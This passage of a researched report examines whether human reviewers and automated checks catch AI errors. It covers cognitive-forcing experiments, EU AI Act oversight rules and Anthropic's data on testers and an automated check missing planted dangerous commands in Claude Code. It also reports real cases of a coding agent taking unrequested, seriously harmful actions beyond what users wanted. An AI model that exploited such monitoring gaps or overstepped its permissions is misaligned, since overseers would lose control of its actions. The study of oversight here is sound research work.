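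| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. In 100 meals, people gave about five more right answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. That could still be a good trade in a job where accepting the AI's errors is especially harmful.

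People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust or like them significantly less. The added time may matter more, since a 30-second wait on each of 100 recommendations would take up 50 minutes of an employee's day. Requiring a click takes almost no time, but people may click nearly every time, as unpaid participants did in the film experiments.

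Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer the slowest one. They also reported that forcing helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. But when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy it and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

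### Questions about an AI-written plan

AI systems increasingly write a plan before carrying out a long task, and users are supposed to catch misunderstandings at that stage. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing steps help users do this, with 214 people in online sessions of about an hour. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

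One group had to pick a step in each AI-written plan and state the assumptions behind it. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that imagined a failure accepted it most often. These two groups differed from each other by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Answering both questions did not significantly reduce overreliance either, though people rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have chosen the longest design without good evidence that it reduced overreliance.

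The abstract describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but this is true only in the sense that it ranked first. Its wording may also have helped more than the type of reasoning it prompted, because an AI model wrote the assumptions questions to fit each plan, whereas the failure questions followed a template. Only 45 people completed the study in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. If less patient people dropped out, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

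The paper's statistical model also contradicts its raw results. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In the model, which adjusts for the task and for personal traits, that group had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. The model also reverses the ranking of all four groups and which tasks were harder. Most likely, accuracy was coded backwards. If so, the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than the control. Someone would need to check the data before a company relied on this result.

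### Partial explanations

Another form of cognitive forcing gives people part of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

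Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the aim is to catch errors, there is little reason to withhold part of an explanation that people can check. The result also supports the maze experiments, since a complete path through a network is easy to verify. It is more useful than another maze study by the original researchers would be, because it comes from a different team and two different tasks.

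Partial explanations might still be worthwhile for trainees, who need to practise the reasoning themselves. But de Jong, who led the partial-explanation experiments, reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that people engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to solve the problem and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. The people who most needed to think harder may therefore have been the least likely to do so.

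### Asking for the person's answer first

If an employee records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't anchor the judgement, and any disagreement becomes visible. In 2019 Green and Chen found that people made better decisions when they answered alone before seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

The drawback of having people answer first is that they may hold on to their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, but participants also disregarded correct advice more often.

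The visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that people can ignore a lot of good advice. Participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI performed as usual, they would have done far better by copying it. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed.

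Having staff answer before they see the AI's answer also means they must work through every case in full, which loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A bank could require staff to answer first only for a random 5% of loans and for the largest ones. The random sample would show how often staff and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Displayed confidence

Showing an AI's confidence in each answer could help people decide which answers to check, provided the confidence matches the AI's accuracy. The results so far are weak. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference.

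On the law school questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, but they accepted fewer of its right ones. Per 100 questions, they gained 3 right answers by correcting the AI's mistakes and lost 4.5 by rejecting its right answers. With groups of 20, this could easily be chance, but the warier staff at the bank showed the same pattern.

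A simple rule would have used the AI's probabilities better than people did. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top option was well ahead of the second, and otherwise used the person's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised the rule after collecting the data, so it needs a test on new puzzles. Still, a bank with a well-calibrated system might do better to send staff only the uncertain cases than to show them a percentage for every case.

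### Practice with a system that makes mistakes

In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants whose training included failures of an automated aid later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only warned that it could fail. This training did not eliminate the risk that people would follow wrong advice. The sample was very small (24 people), and the task was running a simulated industrial process.

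*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that feedback on outcomes helps people learn when to rely on AI. Such training could work better than a general warning, because an employee might learn that the system misjudges self-employed borrowers and keep trusting it on everyone else. Studies in this area also commonly use practice with feedback to get participants used to the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice mazes, including some where the AI was wrong, because people in early trials had behaved erratically at first. Since everyone practised, the experiments can't show how much the practice helped.

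The main risk is that staff will come to trust the system too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became reluctant to use a good forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. If the system is wrong in a third of the training cases, staff may expect a similar error rate at work, even if it is actually wrong only once in 1,000 cases. Trainers should therefore tell staff the real error rate and include plenty of cases where the system is right and the employee's first instinct is wrong.

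### Would these results replicate?

Research on remedies for overreliance has several of the features that made ego depletion and social priming look stronger than they were. Most participants were online workers who spent an hour or less on unfamiliar tasks, such as mazes and meal photographs. Independent teams have directly replicated few of the experiments.

Chance could also explain part of the original cognitive forcing study's result. The researchers measured overreliance on two decisions: which ingredient to remove, and the complete replacement. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance only on the first. On the second, overreliance was 30% without forcing and 26% with it. The researchers tested nine designs and reported six, describing the other three as exploratory. They also excluded 49 of 260 participants for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, a reasonable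 rule but one of several they could have chosen.

The result may still be true, but the median effect in the SCORE project shrank by about 60% on replication. If this effect shrank as much, the reduction in overreliance would be about 6 percentage points instead of 16. That is a rough guess, but a more sensible figure to plan with than 16.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in a more realistic setting, where three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The task and steps differed from those in the meal experiment, so the result doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that forcing can't be relied on in a new setting without being tested there.

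The evidence is stronger for explanations that make an AI's answers easier to check. It includes preregistered predictions, a repeated result and a similar finding from another team. The mechanism is also straightforward and doesn't depend on people trying harder than they want to. However, anyone can see an error in a maze or network once the path is drawn, and errors in many office decisions are harder to show.

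Nearly all of these findings concern a person's first encounter with a remedy. De Jong notes that researchers have mostly tested such strategies in single sessions, and warns that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Employers who set speed targets may also remove a step that slows work. There are some longer studies. In one, Kahr and colleagues followed logistics professionals who used an AI planning system, but they studied how trust developed and did not test a remedy.

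A bank could run the missing trial. It could randomly assign reviewers to the current screen or a new one, plant known errors among their cases, and compare the groups for two or three months. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept would take about 390 planted errors in each group. Ten reviewers per group, each seeing 40 planted errors a month, would reach that number in one month, though the bank would need more in practice. The bank should also have a second person check a sample of the rejected recommendations, and compare the last month with the first to see whether the remedy's effect has faded.

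## Does a human in the loop catch an AI system's mistakes?

Organisations often rely on human review without running a trial like that. They require a person, called a human in the loop, to review or approve an AI system's output or action, and they assume this person will notice and stop serious errors. Lawmakers have written rules based on the same assumption.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also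 be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

A provider could meet all these conditions without anyone catching an error. A bank employee who has a large override button and has attended a talk on automation bias could still approve almost every bad loan.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth objects that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for the job, and how long they could keep it up. He is not quite right about skill, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article limits an overseer's workload or sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

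Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. If each person caught 70% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would catch 91%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

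These rules do not apply yet. High-risk systems for uses such as employment and credit were due to come under them on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the date that applies to them must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. So a private bank that starts using a loan system in November 2027, and never significantly redesigns it, may never have to meet Article 14.

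### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that an algorithm makes alone, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required an agency to test how well people oversee an algorithm before adopting it.

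Green's first objection is that people oversee algorithms badly. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms that predict reoffending, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. The power to override an algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

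Green also objects that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, then blame that official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the investigators deserved some blame, but that the people who chose and sold the system deserved more.

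He finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion offers less protection than the court suggested.

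Green's argument is more convincing about blame than about adoption. To show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad algorithms, he would need cases where an agency would have rejected an algorithm without a human reviewer. His examples suggest that this happens but don't establish it. A human decision-maker can also be worth having for other reasons, such as hearing someone's side of the story.

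Green would keep people in these decisions. He wants agencies to run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and to publish the results and get public approval before adopting it. The requirement is sensible even if he is wrong about legitimacy, because the experiments would show whether reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes.

### One dangerous command in each session

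Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check blocks risky commands and lets the rest run. Anthropic tested human approval directly before making this change, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the evidence for it.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

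The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

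Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, so that the miss rates could be multiplied, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, rather than six.

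Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

### How far to trust the result

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own database, and in the film experiments people relied less on bad AI advice when errors cost them money. The testers also knew it was an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual or more confident that nothing could go wrong.

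The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command just as often at the start. Testers may also have become habituated to the prompts, or learned that they are nearly always harmless. A better test would give everyone sessions of the same length and place the dangerous command at a random point.

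Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had almost stopped refusing anything. Their skill is also unclear, because Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers" while the caption of its chart calls them developers. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the caption in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

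Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that users no longer needed to approve each command, and it does not explain how it chose the dangerous ones. If it chose the kinds of command that its check was built to block, the check's 89% would be too high. This matters less for the testers' result, since the commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Chance is also a minor concern, because the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% that testers caught runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss 46%.

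Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic included some of the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action, so people do stop some real errors, but we can't tell from these cases what share they stop.

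Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that they could use to cause harm. That would also limit the damage from the 110 commands that neither the testers nor the check caught.

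### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Many of them may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from this rate, but the rate alone can't establish that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

Regulators have made a similar mistake. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A bank could pass that test by having its staff randomly reject a few good loans that the algorithm had approved.

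Users' settings are better evidence that people don't want to review every command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. A company that relies on users to approve each step should therefore find out how many have turned off the approval prompts.

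People respond quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of them. A plan describes the whole task before the agent starts, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt might concern the sixtieth command of the afternoon, a step the user never thought about. This difference suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with many small ones.

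In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of how people check an agent's work, and found that people's idea of a correct result could change as they checked it. A user may therefore reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind, so more rejections don't show that users catch more errors.

Some companies have started to ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, but interruptions are no better evidence than approvals that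 users catch errors.

Reviewing an agent's work only after it has finished is unsafe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that some errors don't show in the finished output, and that the agent may already have done something damaging or irreversible. If a person reviews only a few decisions, the review is most useful just before an action that nobody can undo.

### When do a person and an AI do better together?

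A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling an AI system that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, it compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. So AI helped people, but on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

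Much depended on which was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
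| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel result suggests that if a bank's system already judges loans better than its staff do, giving staff the final say could lead to more mistakes. This risk will apply to more tasks as AI systems improve.

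However, these experiments mostly measured average performance, which may not be what a safety reviewer is there to improve. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI on 20 small loans but stops one ruinous loan could still save the bank money. The baseline also slightly favoured people or AI working alone, because the team picked the better performer after seeing the results, and luck sometimes helps decide which one does better. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Publication bias is less of a worry than usual, since it would probably have favoured studies in which people and AI worked well together.

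*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the team found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems might have changed the result. But the team's later work on generative AI found another loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

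The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong, but the pattern matches the 2024 study. People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason to give people the parts they do best instead of asking them to approve everything.

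### Conversation or an approve button

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, are more optimistic about people who can talk to the AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Alone, they got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. The weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 39% by itself but still raised their accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

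The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw AI advice and explanations but could not reply to the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who did not.

An approve button is much more like the older experiment, so a company might get better results by letting reviewers question an agent before they decide. But the two sets of data involved different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. A model that fails a question by itself may also find the answer after a useful hint, whereas printed advice can't change. An agent's assurance that an action is safe is not independent evidence, and Hallsworth adds that language models give fluent, careful-sounding accounts of their own work, which may reassure reviewers who ought to be suspicious.

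### Reviewers who do catch errors

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, says that most earlier research either used artificial checking tasks or was purely conceptual.

One of the best field examples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An algorithm scores each report for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

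These workers had information besides the algorithm's output, since they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. They were also experienced, and each decision was important enough to deserve some thought. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and its algorithm was old and fairly simple. Airport screeners, who caught about 86% of the planted threats in the field study, can also judge the X-ray image for themselves.

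People can put effort into checking an AI system's work and still miss its mistakes if they lack the right information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no obvious sign of failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file and ran the tests is therefore poor evidence of a good review, and so is the reviewer's own assurance.

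Reviewers also need time, so a company that gives each employee several agents to supervise should expect each agent to get less attention. Oversight may be tiring too. Hallsworth describes a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with more oversight work may have harder jobs.

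Even when a reviewer spots a mistake, their authority to correct it matters. If a bank employee needs a manager's signature to reject a loan but can approve it with a click, the employee will not raise some correct objections. Allegheny's staff overcame a similar obstacle, but a bank would have to check whether its own staff do.

### What an oversight claim has to show

Suppose a bank tells its regulator that its loan system is safe because an employee reviews every recommendation. The most important figure missing from that claim is the share of wrong recommendations that employees catch and stop. The bank can estimate this share by planting known errors, as airports do, and should report it alongside the share of good recommendations that employees reject.

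If the bank also uses an automated check, a realistic set of planted errors must include some that the check misses, because the employee could add protection only against those. In Anthropic's study, that would have meant judging the testers by the 5% they caught among commands that got past the check, instead of by their overall rate of 13.6%.

The bank should run the test during normal work, with the usual number of cases, the usual deadlines and no warning. An employee who knows that today's batch contains ten errors will search more carefully than one who expects none. Errors should also be as rare as possible while still giving the bank enough of them for the test, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

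The bank needs a large test to show that employees rarely miss errors. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, the bank can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, because people who missed one in ten would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To say with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100, the bank would need them to catch all of 299 planted errors. If they missed any, the bank would need to plant more errors to support the same claim.

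The bank must then repeat the test, because staff leave, workloads grow, and people get used to a system that is nearly always right. The AI system also changes, and a new version may make mistakes that reviewers have never seen. The detection rate for last year's version is weak evidence about this year's, so a major update should trigger a new test, as should a large change in workload.

Finally, the regulator needs to know how many errors remain after review. Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands. At the rates in Anthropic's study, human approval alone would let 864 through, the automated check alone 110, and the two together 104. A regulator or a customer could ask for figures like these before accepting human review as a safeguard, although Article 14 does not require providers to publish them.
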